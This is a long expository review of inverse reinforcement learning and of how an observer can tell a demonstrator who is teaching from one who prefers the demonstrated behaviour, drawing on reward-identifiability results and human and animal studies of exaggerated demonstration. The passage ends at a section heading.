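Amin and Singh let the observer choose the environments in which she watches the same agent. The agent's behavior in each environment rules out every reward under which that behavior would not have been optimal. If the observer can arrange the connections between states however she likes, she needs only a small (logarithmic) number of environments to identify the reward up to its scale and an added constant. If she has to choose from a fixed set, picking the environment she expects to be most informative each time is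 close to the best she can do.

Often, though, the observer has to make do with the environments she finds. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when two are enough. Suppose two people share a reward $r$ but act in different environments. Let $\pi^i(a \mid s)$ be the probability that person $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, $T^i$ the chance of each next state, $\gamma_i$ the discount on later rewards and $v^i(s)$ the total value she expects from state $s$ onward. Then for both people

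$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi^i(a\mid s)+v^i(s)-\gamma_i\sum_{s'}T^i(s'\mid s,a)\,v^i(s')$$

The observer sees the choices but not the values $v^i$. With only one person, she could choose any values and find a reward that fits. With two people, both versions of the equation must give the same reward for every state and action. If there are $|S|$ states, there are $2|S|$ unknown values and a set of linear equations linking them. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of those equations has rank $2|S|-1$, meaning that the equations determine everything except that constant.

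Two copies of the same environment fail this test. If part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does, no number of people or environments is enough to identify the exact reward. For example, an extra reward for sunny days wouldn't change anyone's route. Rolland and colleagues point out that the observer may not need the exact reward, and they give conditions under which two environments are enough to find the best behavior in a third.

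*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the single-environment limits to continuous states and actions, and adds that behavior does not constrain the reward at all in situations the person never encounters. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that behavior in one environment does not determine a person's attitude to risk, although optimal behavior in every possible environment would. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that even unlimited feedback of several kinds, including corrections and comparisons between routes, can leave the reward ambiguous in one environment when another environment would settle it. The available routes need to differ in the relevant respects. For example, nobody can learn what grass is worth to a person from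 routes that all cross the same amount of it.

### When no single reward fits

An observer who wrongly assumes that the teacher is literal will get inconsistent estimates as she sees more paths. As the last column of the table shows, she would estimate the value of a grass tile at 2.00 on the original path and 0.92 on the path with three tiles. For a real grass lover, she would get 2.00 on both. If she fits a single value to the teacher's behavior on both paths, with equally many walks on each, the best fit is about 1.14. She would then expect the teacher to take the one-tile detour 53 percent of the time and the three-tile detour 92 percent of the time, but the true figures are 73 and 85 percent. A mismatch like this is evidence that something in her model is wrong.

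Economists have an exact version of this check, which Krishnamurthy (2025) presents in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. Suppose apples cost \$2 and pears \$1, and a shopper buys four apples and one pear. The next day the prices are swapped, and she buys one apple and four pears. Each day she spends \$9 when the other day's basket would have cost only \$6. The first purchase suggests that she prefers the basket with more apples, and the second suggests the opposite. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed set of preferences can explain both. Afriat's theorem states that if a shopper's purchases contain no contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles through many baskets, some fixed utility function fits them all.

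Krishnamurthy applies the theorem to radars. An aircraft varies its maneuvers, which serve as the prices, and the observer checks whether the radar's responses are consistent with maximizing a single objective. The basic test assumes exact maximization, so noisy choices require a statistical version.

The test is easy to pass because it allows any utility that increases with every good. The teacher's choices in the table would pass a similar test on the grass path, since they fit a literal walker who enjoys the first grass tile and soon tires of the rest. An observer who takes the mismatch between 2.00 and 0.92 as a sign of teaching assumes that enjoyment adds up from tile to tile.

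The fit can also be poor for other reasons, such as when the candidate rewards leave out something the person cares about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot estimate how well any of its candidate rewards explained what people showed it. People guided the robot's arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, which the candidate rewards took into account, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right reward. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the candidates took into account, its confidence was low after every demonstration.

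So far the warning worked as intended, but two of the laptop demonstrations passed too close to the laptop, and this clumsiness alone lowered the robot's confidence when it considered all 12 together. In another arrangement, some of the people avoiding their own bodies also happened to steer clear of the laptop, and the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion from one of those demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues expect more varied data to help, because a wrong reward is less likely to fit all of it. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of how people choose. So an observer on the grass path could not learn from a warning whether the walker is teaching or cares about something she hasn't thought of, such as shade.

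Finding a reward that fits every setting proves little when there are only a few settings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies people who share a reward but differ in how heavily they discount the future. In a toy problem with two such people, the researchers found a reward that reproduced both people's behavior for every pair of discount rates they tried, including wrong ones. About 40 percent of those rewards did badly on new tasks. With their full sets of people, the researchers found that only the correct discount rates fit.

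### Does a person plan the same way everywhere?

Comparing settings makes sense only if the walker chooses in the same way in each. If she taught on a quiet path but hurried along a busy one, her choices would fit neither someone who always teaches nor someone who always likes grass. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explicitly assume that people plan in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They call this a strong assumption because people probably have different habits and biases in different kinds of tasks. It is more plausible for two garden paths than for a garden path and a game with colored tiles.

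It isn't sufficient either, because it doesn't rule out the perverse walker who wants the opposite and pursues it badly in every environment. Shah and colleagues therefore add one of two further assumptions. The first is that people are close to optimal, which excludes her but doesn't distinguish the teacher from the grass lover. The second is that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks, which can help distinguish them. If an observer has watched a walker teach in tasks with known rewards and estimated her κ at 4.81, then the lesson accounts for both unexplained points on the original grass path, leaving none to attribute to a liking for grass. But people may care more about some lessons than others. Someone who works to save a partner from losing money, for example, may not care whether a stranger learns about lawns.

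Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's way of planning from simulated data, with mixed results. Learning it could work better than assuming the wrong one, but errors in the neural network that stood in for the planner outweighed this benefit. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes a more successful approach, which skips the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behavior. On Shah and colleagues' benchmark, it came close to the highest possible score. It also worked on behavior meant only to communicate. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, the demonstrations were only gestures toward the target. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards.

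The method needs many examples with known rewards, and people must behave the same way in training and in use. It also can't distinguish between explanations that lead to identical behavior. With enough data, its estimate approaches the average of the rewards that could have produced the observed behavior. If half of its examples came from teachers and half from grass lovers, it would estimate the reward for grass at +1 after any walk on the original path, which is wrong for both groups. If someone refused the detour with three tiles and one extra step, it would estimate 0.09, which is nearly right for the teachers, who make up most of those who refuse.

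### Useless lessons and likely goals

An observer can also keep the same path and change whether the lesson is useful elsewhere, as it was in the tile task, where the learner faced a different grid. Suppose the learner on the original grass path is about to move to a town without lawns. A teacher who wants to be useful now has no reason to make the detour, so she takes it with probability 0.269, like any neutral walker. The grass lover still takes it with probability 0.731. Taking the detour therefore favors the love of grass by about 2.7 to 1, and skipping it favors teaching by the same ratio.

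Here the walker's choices change although the tiles and the steps do not, so a liking that wears off after the first tile wouldn't explain the change. But the test depends on why she teaches. In Ho and colleagues' formula, κ rewards the teacher for a true belief whether or not the learner can use it. Someone who teaches from habit, or who enjoys being understood, might act as before and look like a grass lover. Digging up the lawn would be a worse way to make the lesson useless, because a grass lover might want to walk on it once more before it was gone.

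Another possibility is to change the goal an observer would expect the person to have. Someone who wants others to notice a signal should avoid movements that look like the pursuit of an ordinary goal, and so should change the signal when the likely goals change. Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues tested this in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*. Players steered a robot arm on a screen to touch buttons for points. Occasionally an alarm went off, and they had to alert a partner who they believed could see the arm but not the buttons or the alarm. There was no real partner, so the players could not learn from anyone's reactions.

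In the first experiment, with 78 people, all the buttons were in the top half of the screen, and the players believed their partner knew this. The players made 69.3 percent of their signals entirely in the bottom half. In ten-second intervals with an alarm, they spent about 2.2 seconds longer there than in intervals without one. In the second experiment, with 77 people, the buttons covered the whole screen, leaving no empty area. Players signaled by repeating movements instead, and made about 9.6 more repetitions in intervals with an alarm.

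In the first experiment, 84.6 percent of the signals in the bottom half also involved repetition, so people don't repeat themselves only when they can't move away. The result still suggests a useful test. Moving the buttons gives a person a reason to leave a certain part of the screen if they are signaling, but not if they just like it there. Similarly, if someone puts an ice cream stand at the far side of the grass, a teacher might look for a patch that leads nowhere, because a learner could think she was taking her usual detour to get ice cream. These players were raising an alarm, though, so we don't yet know whether people who teach a reward adjust in the same way.

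### A teacher who expects to be misread

So far, the learner has not considered that the teacher might like grass. Suppose instead that he gives equal chances to three values, −2, 0 and +2, and still assumes that she is literal. On the original path, the detour now lowers his belief in the true value, 0, from 0.333 to 0.257, because someone who likes grass would be even more likely to take it. The short route raises that belief to 0.374. A teacher with κ = 4.81 who foresees this takes the detour with probability 0.173, less often than if she weren't teaching.

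She can show that she is neutral about grass much more clearly if the learner sees her walk in two places. In the first, the shortest route crosses three grass tiles, and the pavement route is one step longer. She walks over the grass. In the second, the shortest route is on pavement, and a detour over three grass tiles is one step longer. She stays on the pavement. Someone who dislikes grass would make the first choice with probability 0.007, and someone who loves grass would make the second with the same probability. After seeing both, the learner's belief that she is neutral rises from 0.333 to 0.976. She takes the shortest route both times, so an observer who looks for teaching by looking for deviations from that route would not detect it.

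Larian and colleagues' algorithm teaches in this way, by choosing informative places and letting the learner take each demonstration literally. In one test, all the grid layouts shared the same reward, and the algorithm needed demonstrations from only about four of them on average for the learner to do as well as possible in layouts it had never seen. The learner did clearly worse with the same amount of teaching from randomly chosen layouts.

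Many teachers can demonstrate only on the path in front of them, so they may have to make it obvious that they are teaching, for instance by catching the learner's eye before stepping onto the grass. Ho and colleagues mention demonstrators who signal that they are signaling and sketch how their model could include them, but their experiments deal with the simpler case.

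## What changing the audience and repeating the demonstration can show

An observer who can't move the walker to another path may still be able to change who is watching her. The grass lover gets her 2 points from the grass, whoever is watching. The teacher gets hers from changing someone's belief, so if there is nobody to teach, or nothing left to teach them, the detour adds a step without earning her any points.

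The table shows how often each of them takes the original detour (one grass tile and one extra step) in front of different audiences. The teacher still has κ = 4.81 and plans one walk at a time. The last column shows how much seeing a single detour raises the odds that the walker likes grass.

| Audience | Teacher | Grass lover | Effect of a detour on the odds of liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learner who is undecided | 0.731 | 0.731 | × 1.00 |
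| Nobody | 0.269 | 0.731 | × 2.72 |
| A learner who is already 95 percent sure that grass is harmless | 0.324 | 0.731 | × 2.26 |
| A learner who started out undecided, after one detour | 0.439 | 0.731 | × 1.67 |
| A learner who started out undecided, after two detours | 0.302 | 0.731 | × 2.42 |
| A new learner who is undecided | 0.731 | 0.731 | × 1.00 |

### Watched and unwatched

When the teacher is alone, she chooses as she did when her learner was moving to a town without lawns. Each detour she takes alone therefore favors the explanation that she likes grass by 2.72 to 1, and each short route favors the explanation that she was teaching by the same factor. The odds reach 20 to 1 once she has taken three more walks of one kind than the other, which happens after about six walks on average.

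Comparing walks with and without a learner also separates the two quantities that the original path mixes together. In private, the log-odds of the detour are $-1+g$, where $g$ is the value of grass to the walker. With an undecided learner watching, they are $-1+g+0.416\,\kappa$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{watched}}(\text{detour})}{P_{\text{watched}}(\text{short})}-\ln\frac{P_{\text{alone}}(\text{detour})}{P_{\text{alone}}(\text{short})}=0.416\,\kappa$$

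The terms for the extra step and the grass have both dropped out, so the observer can estimate κ without knowing what either is worth to the walker. An error of 0.1 in one of the measured log-odds shifts the estimate by 0.24, about half as much as it could with the three-tile path.

Experimenters have made this comparison with movements larger than the task needs. McEllin's *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action* describes an experiment in which 12 pairs of people used a xylophone projected onto a table. One member of each pair, the demonstrator, learned four-note melodies. The demonstrator played each melody twice alone, wearing headphones, while the partner faced the wall. Then the partner turned around, the demonstrator played the melody twice more, and the partner tried to repeat it. Lifting the mallet higher doesn't change the note, but demonstrators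 lifted it higher when they played for their partner (F(1,11) = 12.75, p = 0.004).

Someone who just enjoyed big swings would also have made them with the student's back turned. Practice or tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference, even though the solo performance always came before the demonstration, because the pairs repeated the whole procedure three times and the height showed no clear trend from one round to the next.

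An experimenter can also keep the partner present and change only what the partner can see. McEllin cites a study by Vesper and Richardson in which two people had to tap a sequence of targets in time with each other, and only the leader knew where the targets were. Leaders raised their hands higher when the follower could see the whole movement than when the follower could see only its start and end. This is a stricter test than comparing people acting with a partner to people acting alone, because the leader had the same partner and task in both conditions.

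In the colored-tile experiment, where only the Show group had an audience, Ho and colleagues also estimated how strongly each participant wanted to inform someone. The estimates were higher in the Show group than in the Do group (p < 0.05). But the two groups were made up of different people, and Milli and Dragan found some evidence that people vary in how much they teach. An outsider trying to explain one walker's detours would do better to compare her behavior with and without an audience.

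Masataka, Koda and colleagues (2009) made the same comparison in wild animals in *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring*. Some long-tailed macaques in the Thai city of Lopburi clean their teeth with human hair, which they once pulled from tourists' heads. The researchers scattered hair from hairpieces around a shrine and filmed seven mothers. They recorded 50 episodes in which only the mother's one-year-old infant was within reach and facing her, and 50 in which no other monkey was near. When the infant was there, the mothers put the hair back between their teeth more often before finishing, snapped their jaws on it more, and spent longer on each bout of cleaning.

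To address whether distraction alone might have broken up the mothers' cleaning, Masataka and colleagues pointed out that the whole episode took no longer with the infant present, and that the mothers took the hair out of their mouths about as often (3.4 times against 3.8). The mothers did roughly the same amount of cleaning in fewer, longer bouts. That counts against simple distraction, and a fixed liking for flossing wouldn't explain the difference either. But the result doesn't establish teaching. The study had only seven mothers, who showed no sign of directing facial expressions or gestures at the infants, and a mother might have had some other reason to hold on to the hair when an infant was within arm's reach.

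The researchers excluded 18 episodes in which another monkey came close and three in which the infant was present but looking elsewhere. If the mothers also exaggerated in front of adults who already flossed or infants who weren't looking, teaching would be a less plausible explanation, but there were far too few of these episodes to tell whether they did.

### An audience without a lesson

People can adjust their behavior for an audience without trying to teach it anything. In two further xylophone experiments, pairs played the melody together. The leaders again lifted the mallet higher than when they played alone, even when the follower had learned the same melody and only needed to keep time. *Distinct kinematic markers of demonstration and joint action coordination?* (2018), which reports these experiments, concludes that no feature of the movement was unique to teaching.

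If a deviation disappears in private, the observer learns that it was for someone and rules out the possibility that the person likes the movement itself regardless of company. She still has to find out its purpose. A person who takes the detour because it looks good to others would also stop when alone, as would someone trying to keep in step with a companion.

A more selective test keeps an audience throughout and changes only whether the audience needs a lesson. Tominaga, Knoblich and Sebanz (2022), in *Expert pianists make specific exaggerations for teaching*, asked pianists to play a piece either as a performance for an audience or to teach novices a technique, such as smooth or detached notes, or loud and soft playing. The pianists exaggerated in specific ways when teaching. Music is a hard case because good playing is already expressive, so a listener who heard only the lesson might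 mistake the exaggeration for the pianist's taste.

### Learners who know and learners who don't

On the grass path, the observer can make the same comparison with two companions, one who is undecided about grass and one who is 95 percent sure it is harmless. The detour would raise the sure companion's belief to 0.991, and the short route would lower it to 0.936. The difference between those beliefs is worth only 0.26 points to the teacher, so she takes the detour with probability 0.324. The grass lover takes it with probability 0.731, regardless of the companion.

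The model predicts that the teacher is most likely to take the detour (probability 0.773) when the learner gives grass about a one-in-three chance of being harmless, because a single detour then changes his belief the most. She is less likely to take it when he is badly mistaken. If he is 95 percent sure that grass is worth −2, one detour raises his belief that it is harmless only to 0.230, compared with 0.039 after the short route. The lesson is then worth 0.92 points, slightly less than the points lost by taking the extra step, and she takes the detour with probability 0.480. An observer who compares a sure learner with a stubborn one may therefore see a smaller difference than expected and wrongly decide that the walker isn't teaching.

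Most studies of how people adjust to a learner's knowledge compare children with adults. Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn (2002) asked mothers to show new objects to infants or to other adults. The demonstrations for infants were simpler, more exaggerated and more broken up, a style the researchers called "motionese". According to Masataka and colleagues, the research behind the idea covered 51 mothers in one study and 42 in another, with infants aged 6 to 13 months. *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration* points out that motionese is strange because parents show infants a different version of the action from the one they want them to learn.

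An infant differs from an adult in more than knowledge. A mother may exaggerate to hold a baby's attention, or because playing with a baby is fun. Comparing children of different ages can help narrow down the explanation. In *Which “motionese” parameters change with children’s age?*, Rohlfing, Vollmer and colleagues (2022) had the parents of 47 children stack cups, put blocks on poles and drop rings into a box. Each parent demonstrated the actions to the child and then to another adult, while a program tracked the parent's hands.

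| | Child of 8–11 months | Adult | Child of 24–30 months | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of demonstration (seconds) | 13.3 | 6.6 | 8.5 | 4.6 |
| Path of the hand, relative to the direct distance | 2.98 | 2.19 | 1.75 | 1.64 |
| Share of the time spent in pauses (percent) | 20 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| Speed while moving (pixels per second) | 149 | 231 | 163 | 248 |

The columns headed "Adult" describe the same parents as the columns to their left. In every age group, parents moved more slowly and paused more for the child than for the adult. The long, wandering paths were more common with the youngest children. Rohlfing and colleagues suggest that the pauses show where one part of the action ends and the next begins, which children of all these ages need, while the large movements mainly attract babies' attention.

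The path of the hand is the measure closest to a detour. Parents of older children took less roundabout paths when demonstrating to their child, as a teacher might when her learner knows more. But they also took less roundabout paths when demonstrating to adults, whose knowledge of cups presumably didn't vary with the child's age. Demonstrations for the child took 2.0 times as long as those for the adult in the youngest group and a similar 1.8 times as long in the oldest. Of the seven features measured, only the roundness of the movement showed a difference between child and adult demonstrations that clearly depended on the child's age. The study gives good evidence that parents demonstrate differently to children and adults, but weaker evidence that they adjust to what a child of a particular age already knows.

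Adult partners make a cleaner comparison, because an experimenter can choose which of them to teach the task. In the two experiments where pairs played the xylophone together, the follower knew the melody in one but not the other. Leaders lifted the mallet more slowly with a follower than alone, but only when the follower didn't know the melody, and the difference between the experiments was statistically significant (p = 0.005). McEllin suggests that a slower rise gives a follower who doesn't know the melody time to see which key is coming next. But the extra height appeared whether or not the follower knew the melody.

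An observer who had measured only height would have concluded that the leaders ignored what their partners knew. This mistake is less likely with a detour, since the walker either crosses the grass or doesn't. To interpret an exaggerated movement, the observer has to know which part of it carries the information.

### Repetition and the same learner

Saying that a walker "keeps crossing the grass" could mean that she crosses the grass tile several times on one walk or once on every walk, and these are different kinds of evidence.

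Both explanations can produce several crossings on one walk. If the learner treats each crossing as a fresh choice, a second crossing earns the teacher about 0.75 points and the grass lover 2, so both still gain if going back loses them half a point. According to *InCHORRRuS*, a review of how adults communicate with infants, teachers do show an action several times in close succession. Two or three crossings in a row are therefore poor evidence against teaching.

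Crossing the grass on every walk is more revealing, because the learner remembers the earlier walks. After one detour, his belief that grass is harmless stands at 0.850. A second detour would raise it to 0.970 and the short route would lower it to 0.813, so the lesson is now worth 0.75 points, less than the extra step. The teacher's probability of taking the detour falls from 0.731 to 0.439, and after a second detour it falls to 0.302. It then settles toward 0.269, as if nobody were there. Three detours in a row have a probability of

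$$0.731\times0.439\times0.302=0.097$$

for the teacher and $0.731^3=0.391$ for the grass lover, so they favor liking by about 4 to 1. One detour followed by two short routes favors teaching by about the same amount.

The teacher's choices also depend on one another, unlike the grass lover's. If she takes the short route first, her learner becomes a little more doubtful, and she takes the detour next time with probability 0.756 instead of 0.439. A record of the walks in order therefore contains more evidence than a count of detours.

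These numbers would change if the teacher planned all three walks in advance. One detour would then be enough, and since it teaches as much on Wednesday as on Monday, she would have no reason to take it early. With no discounting, she takes the first detour only half the time, and three detours in a row favor liking by 5.4 to 1.

Fading also takes longer when the learner starts out badly mistaken. When the learner starts out 95 percent sure that grass is bad, the teacher's probability rises from 0.480 on the first walk to 0.755 after one detour, then falls to 0.654 after two. If an observer stopped watching after two walks, the teacher would seem to be growing keener on grass.

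The xylophone demonstrators may have been in a similar position. They played each melody for the same student in three separate rounds, and the extra height did not clearly fade. But the students still had more to learn, since they hit about 11 percent of the keys wrongly in the first round and about 8 percent in the third, and the demonstrators could hear the mistakes. With only 12 pairs, the experiment could also have missed a moderate decline in the extra height. The result shows that an exaggeration can persist through several repetitions for one learner, but the experiment didn't test what would happen once the student had mastered the melody.

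### A new learner

If detours become less frequent, the observer has to rule out explanations other than teaching. The walker may be tired of the extra step or have had enough of the grass. Introducing a new learner helps distinguish these explanations from teaching. If the new learner is undecided, the teacher's probability of taking the detour returns to 0.731, but a tired walker is still tired. The most useful order is one learner, then another, then the first again. If a teacher takes the detour on the first two walks, the probabilities for the three walks are 0.731, 0.731 and 0.439, whereas the probability for someone who is only getting tired declines steadily.

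Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, used this design with stories. Twenty speakers watched a three-minute Road Runner cartoon and told the story three times. Half told it to one listener, then to another, then to the first again. The other half told it twice to one listener and then once to another. The listeners expected a memory test, and the speakers were told to give as much detail as possible every time, which should have discouraged them from leaving anything out.

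Speakers still left things out when the listener had already heard the story. Compared with a retelling to a new listener, they mentioned 2.5 percentage points fewer of its events (about two of the 85 on the researchers' list) and used 0.87 fewer words for each event. A retelling to a new listener differed from the first telling by only 0.7 percentage points and 0.1 words, both well within the margin of error. The order of the retellings made no difference. The words that stayed the same also sounded slightly different. Other people who later heard them in isolation understood them better if the speaker had said them to a new listener.

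The effects are small, but they match the pattern we would expect from a teacher on the grass path. Fading depended on what the listener had heard, and having told the story before made little difference by itself. Galati and Brennan think speakers can adjust in this way because they need to remember only whether this listener has heard the story. The teacher on the grass path needs to remember much the same thing.

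*Repetition vs. listener accommodation* (Vajrabhaya and Pederson, 2012) found a different result for gestures. In this study too, 20 speakers told a story to one listener, then another, then the first again. The researchers measured how large the gestures were and whether speakers moved their fingers, wrists, elbows or shoulders. The gestures shrank steadily across all three tellings and did not get larger again for the new listener. Vajrabhaya and Pederson conclude that repetition, more than any adjustment to the listener, made the gestures smaller.

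An exaggeration can fade in front of one learner because of practice, so fading alone is weak evidence of teaching. And if the exaggeration doesn't return for a new learner, the person may still have been communicating when she first made it. Habit may affect the size of a hand movement more than the decision to mention an event. A detour over grass is a decision about where to go, so it is probably more like deciding to mention an event than like the size of a gesture, but nobody has run the experiment with detours.

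Researchers also need to repeat the walk for the same learner, which is the condition easiest to leave out. Galati and Brennan describe a study by Bard and colleagues in which people gave directions to one partner and then to another. Their words became less intelligible for the second partner, although he was hearing the directions for the first time, and Bard and colleagues concluded that speakers ignore what listeners know when pronouncing words. But nobody in that study repeated the directions to the same partner, so it couldn't show whether speech would have become even less clear for someone who had heard them before. A later, unpublished study by Gregory, Healy and Jurafsky included both conditions and found that speakers shortened words more for the partner who already knew the information. Similarly, an observer who sees detours on the grass path decline from one learner to the next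 needs to see the walk repeated for the first learner to know whether the change of learner slowed the decline.

### When the learner responds

So far the teacher has had to infer her learner's belief from the walks he has seen, but his reactions can also reveal it. If he strolls across the grass after the first detour and she takes this to mean that he is certain, she has nothing left to teach, and her probability of taking the detour again falls to 0.269. If he was instead looking at his phone and asks whether people are allowed on the grass, he is as undecided as before, and she takes the detour again with probability 0.731. The grass lover takes it again with probability 0.731 in both cases.

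A second detour helps the observer choose between the two explanations only if the learner has already understood the lesson. In that case, it shifts the odds toward liking by a factor of 2.72. If he has missed the lesson, both explanations predict a second detour equally, so the observer learns nothing from it.

People do seem to respond to such signals. In *An experimental investigation of how addressee feedback affects co-speech gestures*, speakers kept gesturing at the same rate when a listener's feedback called for clarification, elaboration or correction, but gestured proportionally less when they only had to confirm something. The signal doesn't have to be verbal. Rohlfing and colleagues discuss earlier work by Pitsch and colleagues, who studied where infants aged 8 to 11 months looked while a parent demonstrated a task. If an infant looked ahead to the next step during a pause, the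 parent tended to treat this as understanding. If the infant looked ahead in the middle of a movement, the parent tended to treat it as inattention and changed the size of the movement. An observer who recorded only that the infant had looked ahead, and not when, would therefore find the parents' reactions inconsistent.

People may adjust less when their audience doesn't respond. Galati and Brennan cite work by Schober showing that people shorten repeated descriptions much less for a silent listener, an imaginary one or a tape recorder than for a partner who can reply. A teacher whose learner walks behind her in silence may keep taking the detour because she can't tell whether he has noticed it. She would then look more like a grass lover, even though she would stop if he spoke.

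### The audience in the demonstrator's mind

All of these tests depend on what the walker believes about her audience. The players in the signaling game with the robot arm had no real partner, and Ho and colleagues paid the people in the Show group as if their partners had done as well as possible. In both experiments, participants' expectations changed their behavior. Similarly, a woman teaching her friend about grass will still take the detour if she doesn't know that he has turned back to fetch his hat.

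The opposite mistake, treating behavior as private when the teacher thinks she may be watched, is harder to avoid, because private behavior requires the observer to be absent or at least unnoticed. Suppose the teacher thinks there is an even chance that an undecided learner is watching from a window. The lesson is then worth 1 point on average, which exactly offsets the extra step, so she takes the detour half the time. Each detour now favors liking grass by only 1.46 to 1, instead of 2.72 to 1. An observer who records these walks as private will overestimate how much the teacher likes grass. The solo performers in the xylophone experiment can't have felt entirely alone, since there was a student in the room and a sensor on the mallet.

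The observer could get around this by coming back after the walker has gone and looking for traces, such as footprints in the dew. That works as long as the walker doesn't expect anyone to look. A park keeper who wants visitors to use the lawn might cross it at dawn so that they will find her footprints, in which case she is walking for an audience even though the park is empty.

The walker can also be wrong about what her learner knows. If she forgets that she has shown him the grass before, she treats him as undecided on every walk and takes the detour with probability 0.731 each time, as the grass lover does. If she assumes that everyone knows about the grass, she takes the detour with probability 0.269 even when her learner would benefit from it. People can differ systematically in whether they adjust to what a listener knows. In *Age-related differences in multimodal recipient design*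 (Schubotz, Ozyurek and Holler, 2019), younger and older adults told short comic stories to someone of their own age who already knew half of each story. Only the younger adults adapted their words and gestures to what the listener knew.

Even a few such teachers weaken the repetition test. Suppose one teacher in five never keeps track of what her learner has seen. The chance that a randomly chosen teacher takes three detours in a row then rises from 0.097 to 0.156, and the evidence favors liking by only 2.5 to 1, down from about 4 to 1. However many detours the observer sees in front of the same learner, the evidence can never favor liking by more than 5 to 1, because one teacher in five behaves just as a grass lover would.

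The observer can get past that limit by telling the walker before each walk that he, the learner, knows grass is allowed and has often walked on it himself. A forgetful teacher would then have no more reason to take the detour than one with a good memory.

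## How people decide between a message and a goal

An observer who could lengthen the path, change the audience and wait for a third detour could often tell whether the walker was teaching or liked grass. People usually see a detour only once, but they still form a view of it. Psychologists have studied what makes people see a message in an odd movement and what makes them look for another explanation.

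### Movements that are hard to explain

*People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* reports the most extensive experiments. They are based on the idea that a communicative movement should quickly make it obvious that it isn't meant to change anything in the physical world. A thumbs-up works well partly because people hardly ever shape their hands that way while doing a physical task. The researchers call such movements "rare", meaning unlikely in someone pursuing an ordinary physical goal. A movement can be inefficient without being rare, because people who make mistakes or avoid hidden obstacles also move inefficiently.

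In the first experiment, 30 people watched videos of a dot moving over a green background. The dot stood for an anthropologist on an island, who was either doing tasks there or communicating with a helicopter overhead. For each of 23 paths, participants rated how likely she was to be communicating, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). The researchers measured how rare a path was by

$$\text{rarity}=1-\frac{d^*}{d}$$

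where $d$ is the distance she traveled and $d^*$ is the shortest distance between the beginning and the end of her path. If she walks 8 meters and ends up 6 meters from where she started, the path scores 0.25. If she ends up back where she started, it scores 1. The average rating rose steeply with rarity, with a correlation of 0.80, and of 0.87 when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. In another experiment, ratings also rose when she retraced her path more often, although the total distance stayed the same.

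These ratings depended on the surroundings as well as the shape of the path. The researchers showed 12 of the paths both on open ground and between lakes that left the anthropologist no other way to go. The average rating was 4.64 on open ground and 2.99 between the lakes.

Participants might have chosen "communicating" only because they couldn't think of anything else the anthropologist could be doing. To check this, the researchers showed the original paths to other people without mentioning communication, and asked them to write down something she might be doing and rate how hard it was to come up with. The correlation between a path's rarity and this difficulty was only 0.10, and 0.38 in a repeat of the experiment. The second figure suggests that strange paths may be somewhat harder to explain, but a separate regression found no significant effect in either sample. People could generally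 find an explanation that didn't involve a message, but preferred the message when the researchers offered it.

The researchers also told participants in the rating experiments that the walker would be communicating in about half of the videos. Suppose a strange path is ten times as probable from someone who is communicating as from someone who isn't. An observer who starts with even odds ends up 91 percent sure of a message, while one who thinks that only one walker in twenty is communicating ends up 34 percent sure. The ratings therefore show which paths look more communicative than others, but not how often people in everyday life would see a message in a detour if nobody had told them to expect one.

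The researchers compared the ratings with a model that calculates how well any possible destination would explain each path. The model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.77, and its errors were mainly on two kinds of path. People gave higher ratings than it predicted when the anthropologist retraced her steps to where she started, and lower ratings when she meandered toward one part of the island. Leaving out those paths raised the correlation to 0.90. The researchers propose that people respond to how early they can tell that a path has no destination, and a meandering path looks for a while like a trip to somewhere. A detour over grass on the way to a gate also looks this way, so people may easily miss the message when the walker is a teacher.

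Later experiments used videos of a woman who stopped stirring a bowl to make a hand movement. Some movements were ordinary, such as wiping her hands. In other versions, she made a similar movement where it could serve no purpose, repeated the movement three times, or did both. Displacing and repeating the movement each made it look more communicative. Other participants' ratings of how weird the movements looked followed a different pattern, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the result.

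The researchers also used a less direct question, asking 59 people in the United States and 59 Tsimane', who live by farming and foraging in the Bolivian Amazon, whether anyone else was in the room. When the movement was both displaced and repeated, participants inferred a second person in 94.9 percent of US responses and 78.5 percent of Tsimane' responses. For ordinary movements, they said the woman was alone in 74.6 and 67.8 percent of responses, respectively. These figures leave out 31 people, 26 of them Tsimane', who gave the same answer to every video. Including them would have reduced the difference between the two kinds of movement.

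When participants instead had to pick the communicative movement from a pair, the Tsimane' chose the displaced one over the ordinary one 56 percent of the time and the repeated one 63 percent of the time. US participants did so 84 and 91 percent of the time. Both groups showed this tendency, but the researchers warn that people from different cultures may have understood the task differently.

In the last experiment, participants explained in their own words what the woman was doing. When the movement was displaced and repeated, 80.8 percent of US answers and 61.8 percent of Tsimane' answers named a message, counting only answers that named either a message or a physical purpose. Of all US answers, 37 percent named neither. Many of these may have only described the movement, for example by saying that the woman was moving her hands up and down. Someone who gave this answer may have had no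 explanation, or may have thought that moving her hands was all she wanted to do.

### Movement for its own sake

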